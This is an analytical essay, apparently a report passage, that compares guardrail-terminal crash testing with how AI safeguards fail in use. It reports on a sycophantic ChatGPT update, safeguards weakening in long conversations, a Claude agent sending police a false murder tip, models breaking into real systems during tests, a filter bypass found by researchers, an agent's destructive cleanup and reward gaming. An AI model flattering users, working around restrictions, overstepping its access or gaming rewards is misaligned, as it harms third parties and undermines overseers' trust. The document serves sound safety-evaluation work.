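The task force then selected 15 crashes to illustrate the kinds of impact the terminals handled badly. The crashes involved the ET-Plus, the ET-2000 and two competing designs, the SKT and the FLEAT.

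| Terminal | Cases reviewed | Cases used as illustrations |
|---|---|---|
| ET-Plus, four-inch | 71 | 7 |
| ET-Plus, five-inch | 8 | 3 |
| ET-Plus, width unknown | 52 | 1 |
| ET-2000 | 8 | 1 |
| SKT | 9 | 2 |
| FLEAT | 3 | 1 |
| Unknown or not applicable | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 161 | 15 |

Seven of the 15 crashes were side impacts, and a car is weaker at the side than at the front. A car that hits the terminal sideways is usually spinning, and the spin can knock the terminal's head out of line, so that the rail kinks and goes through the side of the car.

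Five of the crashes were corner impacts, in which one of the car's headlights hits the terminal. In Missouri, a driver fell asleep with the cruise control on and drifted into a four-inch ET-Plus, which struck the car just inboard of the right headlight. About 15 feet of rail fed through the head properly before the car began to pivot and the rail kinked. A second kink formed farther along and came through the firewall on the driver's side.

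The other three were high-energy impacts, in which the vehicle was heavier or faster than those in the tests. Such a vehicle pushes the head farther along the rail, giving the head more chances to go out of line.

The task force also blamed faulty installation and repair, uneven ground, and terminals in the wrong place. It could not tell how much these mattered, because laboratories test terminals in ideal conditions.

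The task force mainly concluded that the evidence "did not suggest" that these weaknesses were limited to the four-inch ET-Plus. The table supports this, since its illustrations include the five-inch version and both competitors. But a weakness can exist in every terminal and still be more common in one, and the task force said its data did not allow it to compare terminals.

The task force advised against any more Report 350 tests. Those tests include no side impacts, no hits as far out as the headlight and none above the standard energy, so a terminal can pass them all and still fail in those crashes. The task force wanted new installations to meet MASH instead. MASH tests shallower angles but does not specifically cover side or corner impacts either, so the task force also called for research on those and for proper studies of terminals in service.

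### Three explanations and the missing evidence

A defective redesign would explain why so many of the complaints concerned the four-inch head, but so would the way they were collected. Harman was looking for failures of that model, and FHWA asked the public for data on the ET-Plus. If the narrower head made the rail jam, wrecked terminals should show signs of it. The task force found only one case in which the rail seemed to have met high resistance inside the head. It thought a damaged section of rail was probably the cause, but could not tell whether the damage occurred before or during the crash. The photographs were taken six days later, and none showed the truck.

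That counts against Harman's theory, though not decisively, given how poor the files were. A fair test would compare how often people are badly hurt when they hit each version. But nobody had counted how often each version was hit, and the channel width was unknown in 52 of the 131 ET-Plus cases. One university study found more deaths with the ET-Plus than with the ET-2000, but outside reviewers doubted its methods.

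National figures are also inconclusive, partly because they cover every kind of terminal, including the old blunt ends. Deaths in which the end of a guardrail did the most harm averaged 63 a year from 2009 to 2013. FHWA (2015) pointed out that these deaths had fallen by 12% since 2005–2008, but they rose from 50 to 71 within the 2009–2013 period.

All terminals of this type depend on the head staying in line with the rail, and this shared limit is the explanation that best fits the crash study. It explains why competing products failed in the same ways, and how the ET-Plus could pass eight tests and still let a rail into a car. It doesn't rule out a bad redesign, since the 2005 change could have made the ET-Plus slightly worse at keeping the head in line, or slightly better, as its designers intended.

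Poor installation could explain why the same model worked at one site and failed at another. To check this, investigators would have needed to know when each terminal was installed, who had repaired it and what it looked like before the crash. Of the five states in the measurement study, only South Carolina had accurate records of when and where it had installed its terminals. The Joint AASHTO-FHWA Task Force suggested that manufacturers stamp or electronically tag each unit.

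The task force did not recommend crash tests comparing the two versions in the corner and side impacts that the crash study had identified, though these would have been a more direct way to find out whether the redesign did harm. Such comparisons are much easier with AI safeguards. A developer that has kept the harmful request and the old version of its filter can run the request through the old and new versions repeatedly, whereas a crash destroys the terminal and often the evidence.

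Virginia, which was suing Trinity, ran some tests outside the standard in the fall of 2015. According to ENR's *VDOT to replace some controversial guardrail terminals*, the ET-Plus passed four standard tests and handled a car hitting it at a shallow angle. But when a truck hit it at five degrees, the rail did not feed through properly and the truck overturned. The state's chief engineer admitted that "some of our testing was guesswork" and said the aim was to find the point at which the terminal became vulnerable.

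The Texas A&M Transportation Institute (2015) called the tests "non-standard and arbitrary" in a letter to the state, and denied that any of the six had met the Report 350 criteria. It accused Virginia of trying to produce a spectacular failure for use in court. Trinity took the results to confirm that the terminal met federal standards. In *Virginia to remove embattled guardrail system from roadways*, Trinity's spokesman called the ET-Plus "the most successfully crash tested product of its kind." His claim may well be true, but the truck overturned at an impact angle that Report 350 does not cover.

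## AI safeguards that passed review and failed in use

AI safeguards have failed in use for four main reasons: the developer changed the product, as Trinity did with the ET-Plus; the tests left out a condition that users later met; someone set the safeguard up wrongly; and people learned to get around it.

Five cases from 2025 and 2026 show these gaps between test and use. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which investigated their own products and chose what to publish. Companies rarely exaggerate their own failures, so the accounts are probably reliable about what went wrong but less reliable about how much harm it did.

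### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

OpenAI trains a model like this partly by scoring its answers to prompts with several reward signals and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

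OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, and the checks covered a lot of ground.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Hands-on testing | Whatever OpenAI's experts noticed while using the model | Some experts thought it "felt" slightly off |
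| A/B test | Reactions of a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch review. The expert testers were uneasy about the model's tone and style but did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good scores and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

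The A/B test was probably misleading. In an A/B test, the developer gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. People like flattery, so the flaw would have improved the new version's results.

The update reached all users by Friday, April 25, and complaints soon followed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that one user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and got them. OpenAI watched the feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change came about three days after the rollout began, and the full restoration about five.

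OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch review and to let behavior problems block a launch even when the numbers look good. It also promised to announce small updates. It had not drawn attention to this update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Willison, a software developer who had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin," compared the longer one to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

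### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm and to respond to distress with empathy. If someone in the United States expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT should refer them to the 988 crisis line. A classifier also checks the model's answers and blocks those that go against this training.

In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on August 26, 2025, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but "after many messages over a long period of time" it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The company thought parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the messages accumulate. It had also seen its classifier let through content it should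 have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was. OpenAI had combined the two safeguards so that one would catch what the other missed, but a long conversation could get past both.

OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which suggests that it discovered the problem through use, not testing. It published the statement after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people turning to ChatGPT in acute crises. It did not give a failure rate or the length at which the safeguards start to weaken. The launch checks that OpenAI had described in May already included questions about suicide, but apparently not in long enough conversations.

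A longer conversation would carry more risk even if the safeguards did not weaken. Suppose a safeguard fails on one message in 1,000. The chance of at least one failure in a conversation of 500 messages is then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. The failure rate and message count are invented, and the formula treats the messages as independent, which they are not. But a test of single messages would measure only the one-in-1,000 rate, while somebody who confides in ChatGPT every night for months faces a risk closer to 39%. If the failure rate also rises with length, as OpenAI found, the risk is higher still.

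OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* points out that a message may look harmless on its own even when it is part of a worrying pattern across a long conversation or several conversations. To find this kind of failure, testers have to write whole conversations or take them from real use, rather than add more prompts to a list.

About a week after the August statement, OpenAI announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. It then consulted more than 170 mental health experts and reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%.

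OpenAI later gave its models "safety summaries," which carry important safety context into the current exchange. With GPT-5.5 Instant, a default model in 2026, these summaries improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Without the starting rates, nobody outside the company can calculate how many unsafe responses remain. OpenAI still called recognizing such slowly emerging risks "a difficult, long-term challenge."

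### The false murder tip

Web forms were the next untested condition. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. "But the instructions did not rule out form submissions," Anthropic admitted, in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

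On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page had no description of the killer.

The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the model had sent it. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable."

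Anthropic published the case two days later, along with several others, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee. Anthropic attributed most of the behavior to "persistence," in which a model that cannot finish a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

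All of this happened in Anthropic's own tests and internal work, but the websites were real, so the limits on the agent were protecting real people. The false tip is the most instructive case because Claude arguably broke none of its rules, unless a false lead in a murder case counts as "destructive." A list of forbidden actions has the same weakness as a crash-test matrix, because somebody has to think of every item in advance.

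Anthropic changed its training to make such behavior less likely. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these." Cutting off access protects outsiders immediately, but it also makes the tests less like the conditions an agent will meet after release.

### A sealed environment that was open to the internet

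An AI safeguard can fail because someone configured it wrongly, just as a good guardrail terminal can fail because a contractor installed it badly. The best-documented case involves one of Anthropic's testing partners, but a business customer that connects a model to its own systems could make the same kind of mistake.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organizations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traced this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet even though Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public versions, so the main barrier protecting outside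 systems was supposed to be the test environment's isolation.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model read, wrote and did, and found three break-ins. But according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed these in August, while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth break-in among them, which had gone unnoticed since January.

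Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This is reassuring, but less so than the large number of transcripts suggests. The only direct evidence of how well the search worked is that it found all four incidents already on record. The arithmetic is the same as for four passed crash tests. A search that missed about half of all such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The known incidents may also have been the easiest to spot, and the second pass relied on a Claude model to judge the conduct of other Claude models.

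### A filter that researchers got past

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt the model that bypassed these safeguards. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model identified software vulnerabilities and in one case supplied an exploit, a means of attacking one. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed no abilities unique to its most powerful class of models. The US government nevertheless imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model until July 1.

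The model came back with a new classifier that stopped the Amazon technique "in over 99% of cases." Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong." The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the requests it blocks.

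The 99% figure applies to a technique that the filter's designers already knew about, and is little evidence of how well the filter would stop a new one. Even with the known technique, an attacker can retry. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. The true chance is probably lower, because real attempts resemble one another and a hundred of them might get the account suspended. Anthropic also expects that anything the filter misses would not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

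The Amazon researchers reported what they found, but most attackers do not. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, financial criminals and commercial spyware vendors. Anthropic observed that the more sophisticated ones "continuously test our safeguards," and it uses what it learns from each operation to strengthen those safeguards.

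Apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers, none of the misuse in that report involved Fable or the Mythos-class models. This is only weak evidence that the stronger safeguards on those models work, because Fable was available for only the last part of the period and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected.

### What AI safeguards have in common with guardrail terminals

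In both fields, the people who designed the tests focused on different problems from the ones that appeared in use. Crash engineers concentrated on high-speed frontal impacts, but the crash study found rails entering cars through the side. OpenAI's safety evaluations concentrated on malicious users, but the sycophantic update affected ordinary people who wanted advice. The designers in both cases had good reason to expect the dangers they tested for.

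Both fields also rely on testers with a stake in the result. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that although the company's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, read this line as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete.

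A company with an interest in the outcome may still report failures honestly. Anthropic published the false tip even though the police had filed it as spam and might never have connected it with the company. But outsiders contributed to at least three of the five discoveries. ChatGPT's users complained about the flattery, Amazon's researchers found the hole in Fable's safeguards, and the fourth break-in was discovered because Anthropic was preparing transcripts for METR. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators embedded in the company.

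The third similarity is that serious failures are rare compared with the number of uses. Anthropic found four break-ins in a search of 481 million transcripts, most of which never involved an internet connection. A benchmark of several hundred prompts has almost no chance of catching a failure this rare unless its designers already know what to look for. Highway agencies have the same difficulty with a guardrail terminal that works in most crashes but occasionally lets the rail through a car door.

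The two records differ in severity, however. Plaintiffs blamed the ET-Plus for at least eight deaths. The AI cases include a tip that landed in a spam folder, several break-ins and a chatbot that flattered users for a few days. Only the failures in long conversations directly involve a risk to people's lives. OpenAI acknowledged that people had used ChatGPT during acute crises but did not say that the chatbot had caused anyone's death.

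### Attackers, identical copies, logs and quick fixes

The comparison with roadside hardware is weakest where people are trying to defeat the safeguard. If a guardrail terminal has done well for ten years and traffic has not changed much, it will probably do well in the eleventh. A filter's good record is weaker evidence of how it will do next year, because later attackers learn from earlier ones. A developer who reasons from highway statistics can therefore be too reassured by a year with few incidents.

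Still, four of the five cases involved no outside attacker. Neither the users whom ChatGPT flattered nor the people in distress were looking for a weakness. The roadside record is a better guide to failures of this kind than to misuse. The agents are an odd case because the model itself worked around the restriction, which a car hitting a guardrail does not do.

Another difference is that every user of an AI model can get the same flaw at once. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update that gave a dangerous answer to one user in 100,000 each week would affect 5,000 people a week. A flawed guardrail terminal spreads only as fast as contractors can install it and does harm only when a car hits it.

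The cause of a failure is easier to find when all copies of a model are identical. OpenAI knew when it had released the new GPT-4o and still had the old version for comparison. The task force that studied crashes involving the ET-Plus guardrail terminal often did not know which version of the terminal had been installed.

Developers can also log use centrally. FHWA had to collect its crash cases from states, newspapers and a businessman who was suing the manufacturer, while Anthropic could search its own records. But a log helps only when somebody searches it for the right thing, and the false tip and the January break-in both went unnoticed in Anthropic's records for months. Logs also cover only the conversation, so OpenAI can see that a user wrote about suicide but not what the user did afterward.

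Methods for combining logs with outside evidence are still immature. In three workshops and a literature review on monitoring AI after deployment, the US standards institute NIST (2026) found repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. Some models have no central log. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy privately, and the developer can't monitor or recall it.

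AI developers can make repairs much faster than highway departments, which may leave hardware in place for 20 years. The developers' speed varied considerably across the five cases.

| Case | In use from | Noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | April 24, 2025 | By April 27, 2025 | New instructions the same night, old version restored over the next two days |
| Long conversations | Unknown | By August 26, 2025 | A series of changes, with work continuing in 2026 |
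| Earliest known break-in | January 2026 | August 2026 | Affected parties notified by September 9, 2026 |
| Fable 5 safeguards | June 9, 2026 | Within days | New classifier on July 1, 2026 |
| False police tip | July 18, 2026 | By October 7, 2026 | Live internet access cut by October 9, 2026 |

OpenAI could fix GPT-4o within days because it had a better version to restore. No earlier version of ChatGPT stayed reliable in long conversations, so fixing that required new research. In the cases of the January break-in and the false tip, most of the delay may have come before anyone at Anthropic knew there was a problem, and faster software updates would not have shortened that part of the delay.

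A quick fix can also go wrong. Fable's new classifier hindered more legitimate programmers than before. OpenAI spread its rollback over a day partly to avoid introducing new problems, a sensible precaution because it had just released an update with an effect that none of its tests had measured.

### The dispute over the word "guardrail"

Politicians, companies and researchers now use "guardrail" for almost any limit on AI, from a filter to an act of Congress. Some people who work with the technology think the word does harm.

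In June 2026, staff at the digital agency dxw debated whether to stop using the word "guardrails" with clients. dxw's *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* (2026) gives the case against the word: a physical guardrail is a solid and fairly predictable barrier, and when it fails, people can usually see the damage and understand where it gave way. AI safeguards lack that clarity, so the word may give clients a false sense of security.

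Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, raise a different objection, aimed mainly at regulation. Engineers know a road's course before they put a guardrail beside it, but AI has too many uses and changes too fast for a regulator to know where the barriers should go. In their example, a ban on racial variables in AI models is meant to prevent discrimination, but a model could still discriminate by using zip codes, which correlate with race.

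They also argue that a guardrail, once installed, protects people "without any further human involvement," so the word encourages regulators to set a rule and then stop supervising. They prefer the metaphor of a leash, which gives the technology room to move but needs somebody to hold it. They would require companies to run their own systems for managing risk, with continuing human oversight, but would keep fixed performance tests for narrow products such as AI-assisted brakes.

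The word "guardrail" would not falsely reassure someone who knows the history of roadside guardrails, and much of this criticism of the term is based on an idealized view of them. How well a guardrail works depends on the soil, the installer and the height of the car that hits it, and after a crash somebody has to notice the damage and replace the terminal. The cause of a failure is not always clear. Twelve reviewers examined 161 selected crash files and could not tell whether one version of the ET-Plus, a guardrail terminal, was more dangerous than another.

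But most people do not know this, so dxw's worry about clients is fair. Coglianese and Crum are also right that a fixed barrier suits a fixed hazard, and people who attack AI filters change their methods. In *New white paper* (2024), which introduced a white paper on the subject, the University of York also asked whether the idea of guardrails was too simple and looked to safety engineering for more specific controls.

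The leash also has a weakness, which one of Coglianese and Crum's examples illustrates. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not work out what she was. A human supervisor sat behind the wheel to take over in such situations, but was allegedly watching television on a phone.

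## What counts as a failure, and out of how many uses

Anyone counting a safeguard's failures has to separate four questions: whether harm occurred, whether the safeguard was involved, whether it failed at its approved task, and whether a better safeguard would have prevented the harm. In the Arizona crash, a woman died, and both the car's software and its human supervisor were involved. Whether either failed depends on what each was supposed to do.

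### A car at 90 mph and a user with a grudge

Suppose a driver hits a guardrail terminal at 90 mph and dies. A car at that speed carries about 2.1 times the energy it has at 62 mph, the speed of the standard test.

Suppose a user complains to a chatbot about a former colleague on Monday, asks on Tuesday when a certain gym closes, and asks on Wednesday which nearby parking lot is emptiest at that hour. The chatbot's filter checks each message separately and correctly passes all three.

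| Question | Driver at 90 mph | User with a grudge |
|---|---|---|
| Did harm occur? | Yes | Only if the user goes after the colleague, which the developer may never learn |
| Was the safeguard involved? | Yes | Yes, it checked every message |
| Did it fail at its approved task? | No, the tests stop at about 62 mph | No, its task was to judge single messages |
| Would a better safeguard have prevented the harm? | Perhaps, but a terminal firm enough for 90 mph might be too stiff for a small car at 60 | Probably, if it could connect the messages |

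Safeguards that connect messages already exist, among them the safety summaries described in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

Crash records do not separate the four questions. The National Academies committee pointed out that when federal records list a roadside device as the most harmful event in a fatal crash, the device may have failed, or the crash may have been beyond what it was designed for, such as a tractor-trailer hitting it. The records can also miss failures. In the committee's hypothetical example, a vehicle hits another vehicle, rides over a barrier and strikes a tree. The barrier failed, but the records may not list it as a harmful event.

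Developers have a reason to define the approved task narrowly. If a filter's job is to judge single messages, a conversation that is harmful only as a whole doesn't count against it. By the same logic, the side impacts in the ET-Plus crash study were not failures, because Report 350 has no side-impact test. Counting every harm as a failure would be no better, since no guardrail terminal can stop a tractor-trailer. It makes more sense to keep two counts, one of failures at the approved task, which cast doubt on the approval, and one of harms that a better safeguard would have prevented, which suggest what the next test should include.

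### Grading the harm

The committee avoided much of this difficulty by defining a roadside device's performance as the shares of all its crashes that end in property damage only, minor injury, incapacitating injury and death. One terminal outperforms another if a larger share of its crashes have mild outcomes, so nobody has to decide whether the device "failed" in each crash.

The severities usually come from the police, who grade each person's injuries on a five-level scale called KABCO. The current wording is in *Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria (MMUCC), 4th Edition Definitions*, and FHWA gives level A as the national definition of serious injury.

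| Code | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| K | Fatal injury | Death within 30 days of the crash |
| A | Suspected serious injury | For example, a broken arm or leg, a crush injury, paralysis, or unconsciousness on leaving the scene |
| B | Suspected minor injury | Visible but less serious, such as bruises or small cuts |
| C | Possible injury | No visible wound, but the person limps or reports pain |
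| O | No apparent injury | No sign or complaint of harm |

Police can misjudge how badly people are hurt in a crash, because they are not doctors and have other duties at the scene. In *Assessing the Accuracy of “Serious Injury” Reporting*, Burdett, Li and colleagues (2020) compared police grades with hospital records in Wisconsin. Of the 2,610 people in the linked records whom police graded A (serious injury) on the KABCO scale in 2017, 62.5% had injuries that were medically minor or moderate. Some of that gap probably comes from different definitions rather than police error, because KABCO counts any broken arm or leg as serious, while the medical scale ranks injuries by their threat to life.

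The researchers found the opposite error, a serious injury graded too low, in only 2.5% of the people graded B, C or O. But that was 439 people, compared with 979 whom police had correctly graded A, so police under-graded about 31% of the seriously injured survivors in the linked records. These errors matter less when engineers compare two terminals, provided police make them equally often for both.

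AI developers have no common scale of this kind. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) found that even the terminology for monitoring was at an early stage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) grades misbehavior by coding agents from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behavior that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 also requires a broader misaligned plan, which OpenAI has not observed in this model.

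This scale grades the agent's conduct, unlike KABCO, which grades the injury. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model, ran a destructive cleanup on three virtual machines that the user had not named, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be gone. The definition of level 3 does not depend on whether the work was lost, although that matters a great deal to the user.

### How many people die at guardrail ends

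From 2010 to 2015, 71 to 110 vehicle occupants died each year in US crashes where the most harmful event was hitting an end terminal, according to the National Academies committee. That is about 0.3% of all occupant deaths.

Even this count depends on the rule for attributing a death to the terminal. In 2015 it was 99 deaths if hitting the terminal had to be the most harmful event in the crash, 184 if it had to be the first harmful event, and 200 if either was enough. FHWA's average of 63 deaths a year for 2009–2013 must come from yet another rule, because the committee's figures would average 73 a year over that period even if nobody had died in 2009.

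The committee also estimates the number of all police-reported crashes in which a terminal was the most harmful event, with annual figures ranging from 8,900 to 12,100. Over the six years, there were 572 deaths in roughly 63,400 such crashes, or nine per 1,000.

### Successes that leave no record

The rate of nine per 1,000 overstates the danger of hitting a terminal because police records miss some of the milder hits. A driver who clips a terminal and drives away leaves no police report. Even when police do record a crash, they may not list hitting the terminal as a harmful event if the terminal worked well.

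These gaps can even reverse a comparison. Suppose drivers hit an old terminal 1,000 times and a new one 1,000 times. With the old one, 100 drive away and 9 die. With the new one, 500 drive away and 8 die. The new terminal is slightly safer, with 0.8% of hits fatal against 0.9%. But it looks worse in police records because they leave out the drivers who drove away. The records show 8 deaths in 500 crashes for the new terminal, or 1.6%, and 9 in 900 for the old one, or 1.0%.

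Repair crews can identify some of the unrecorded hits because damaged terminals have to be fixed, but many states lack an adequate inventory of what they have installed.

AI safeguards also have invisible successes. If someone wants help with a weapon but doesn't ask because they expect a refusal, there is no incident and no log entry. A refusal does leave an entry, so AI developers see more of their successes than highway engineers do. But the entry shows only that the safeguard blocked a request. The user may have been a novelist, or an attacker who then got the answer elsewhere.

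The filter's mistakes are harder to find. If it misses a harmful answer, the conversation stays unmarked in the log, and the user who wanted the answer has no reason to complain. Unlike highway records, which mainly lack successes, the log is mainly missing recognized failures.

### Four denominators for one set of failures

A safeguard's failure rate is the number of times it fails divided by its exposure, the number of times it has to work. A guardrail terminal's exposure is the number of times a vehicle hits it. Exposure for an AI safeguard can be counted in several ways.

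Take an invented coding assistant. In one week, 100 requests for working malware get past its safeguards, each from a different user.

| Denominator | Number in the week | Failure rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get malware | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | How often the safeguards let an attempt through |
| Users | 2 million | 1 in 20,000 | How common successful misusers are |
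| Conversations | 20 million | 1 in 200,000 | How rare such failures are in overall use |
| Agent actions, such as running a command | 100 million | 1 in 1 million | How rare they are relative to everything the agent does |

The rate per attempt is a thousand times the rate per action, although both are based on the same 100 failures. A developer could truthfully publish any of the four rates. If the product becomes more popular and harmless use doubles, the rate per conversation halves, even though the safeguards are no better.

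In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at the self-driving car company Waymo borrow two criteria from actuaries for a good measure of exposure. The measure should be proportional to the expected loss, and it should be objective and cheap to obtain and verify.

For misuse, the number of attempts is the denominator most closely tied to the expected loss. But someone has to decide which requests count as attempts, and a disguised request that gets past the filter may also go unrecognized in the count, and so be missing from both the failures and the attempts. Retries also make the failure rate per attempt look reassuringly low, since an attacker who is blocked 99 times may still get the malware on the next try.

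Conversations and users are easy to count, and failure rates per conversation or per user suit flaws that need no attacker, such as flattery, because these can affect anyone. Rates per action suit limits on an agent, because those limits apply at every step, but one long task may contain thousands of harmless steps that lower the rate.

Real figures also change with the denominator. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures measure how often a safeguard was needed, not how often it failed. OpenAI reported failures only as percentage reductions.

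### OpenAI's rates per 100,000 turns

OpenAI has since published rates based on ordinary use. It forecast in July 2026 that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take a random sample of real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have a new model write the next answer. Another model then grades that answer. Because the sample reflects ordinary use, the share of bad answers is an estimate of the rate after release.

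Failure rates in ordinary use are very different from those on difficult tests. In OpenAI's tests on hard prompts about sexual content, GPT-5.6 Sol gave an unsafe answer 5.2% of the time. The forecast for ordinary use was 0.07% of turns, about 74 times lower. Both figures are for the model without its filters.

When Williams and colleagues checked the forecasts against real traffic, most were within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking," a way of gaming its training rewards that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the measured rate was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, although they were usually more accurate where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

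The denominator is also incomplete. The study covered only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and it excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attachments. Someone planning serious misuse might well prefer a temporary chat.

These rates are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) implied about 47 harassment violations per 100,000 outputs in March, more than five times the July figure. But OpenAI changed its method significantly in between, so the drop does not prove that the model improved. The rates cover only one layer of protection, since a filter may stop a harassing answer before anyone sees it.

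### Why automated driving counts miles

In automated driving, the usual denominator is miles. Scanlon and colleagues cataloged nearly 20 studies from the past decade that compared self-driving vehicles with a benchmark, and all of them used miles. The denominator makes a big difference. US road deaths fell by only 12% between 1976 and 2024, from 44,525 to 39,345, but people drove so much more that deaths per 100 million miles fell by 64%, from 3.35 to 1.20.

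Federal rules make operators of automated vehicles report crashes but not mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Waymo has published both and, according to a paper by its own staff, was the only company known to have done so as of December 2025.

A vehicle's crash rate per mile depends partly on where it is driven. One company's automated cars in San Francisco began in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, they moved into busier areas, where the expected crash rate for human drivers was more than 30% above that average. Their crash rate could have risen even if the software had not changed. Similarly, Williams and colleagues found that ChatGPT's misbehavior rates often varied more while a single model was in use than between models, perhaps partly because OpenAI updated the system prompt.

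The robotaxi and human figures must also use the same unit. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. If analysts count every crashed robotaxi but take the human benchmark from a table of crashes, the robotaxis look worse than they are. The correction is arithmetically right, although it favors Waymo.

### Wrongful blocking

A safeguard can also do harm by acting when it should not. One estimate attributes 320 deaths up to the start of 2009 to airbags going off, while NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. AI safeguards usually do this kind of harm through wrongful blocking, in which a filter or a model refuses a legitimate request.

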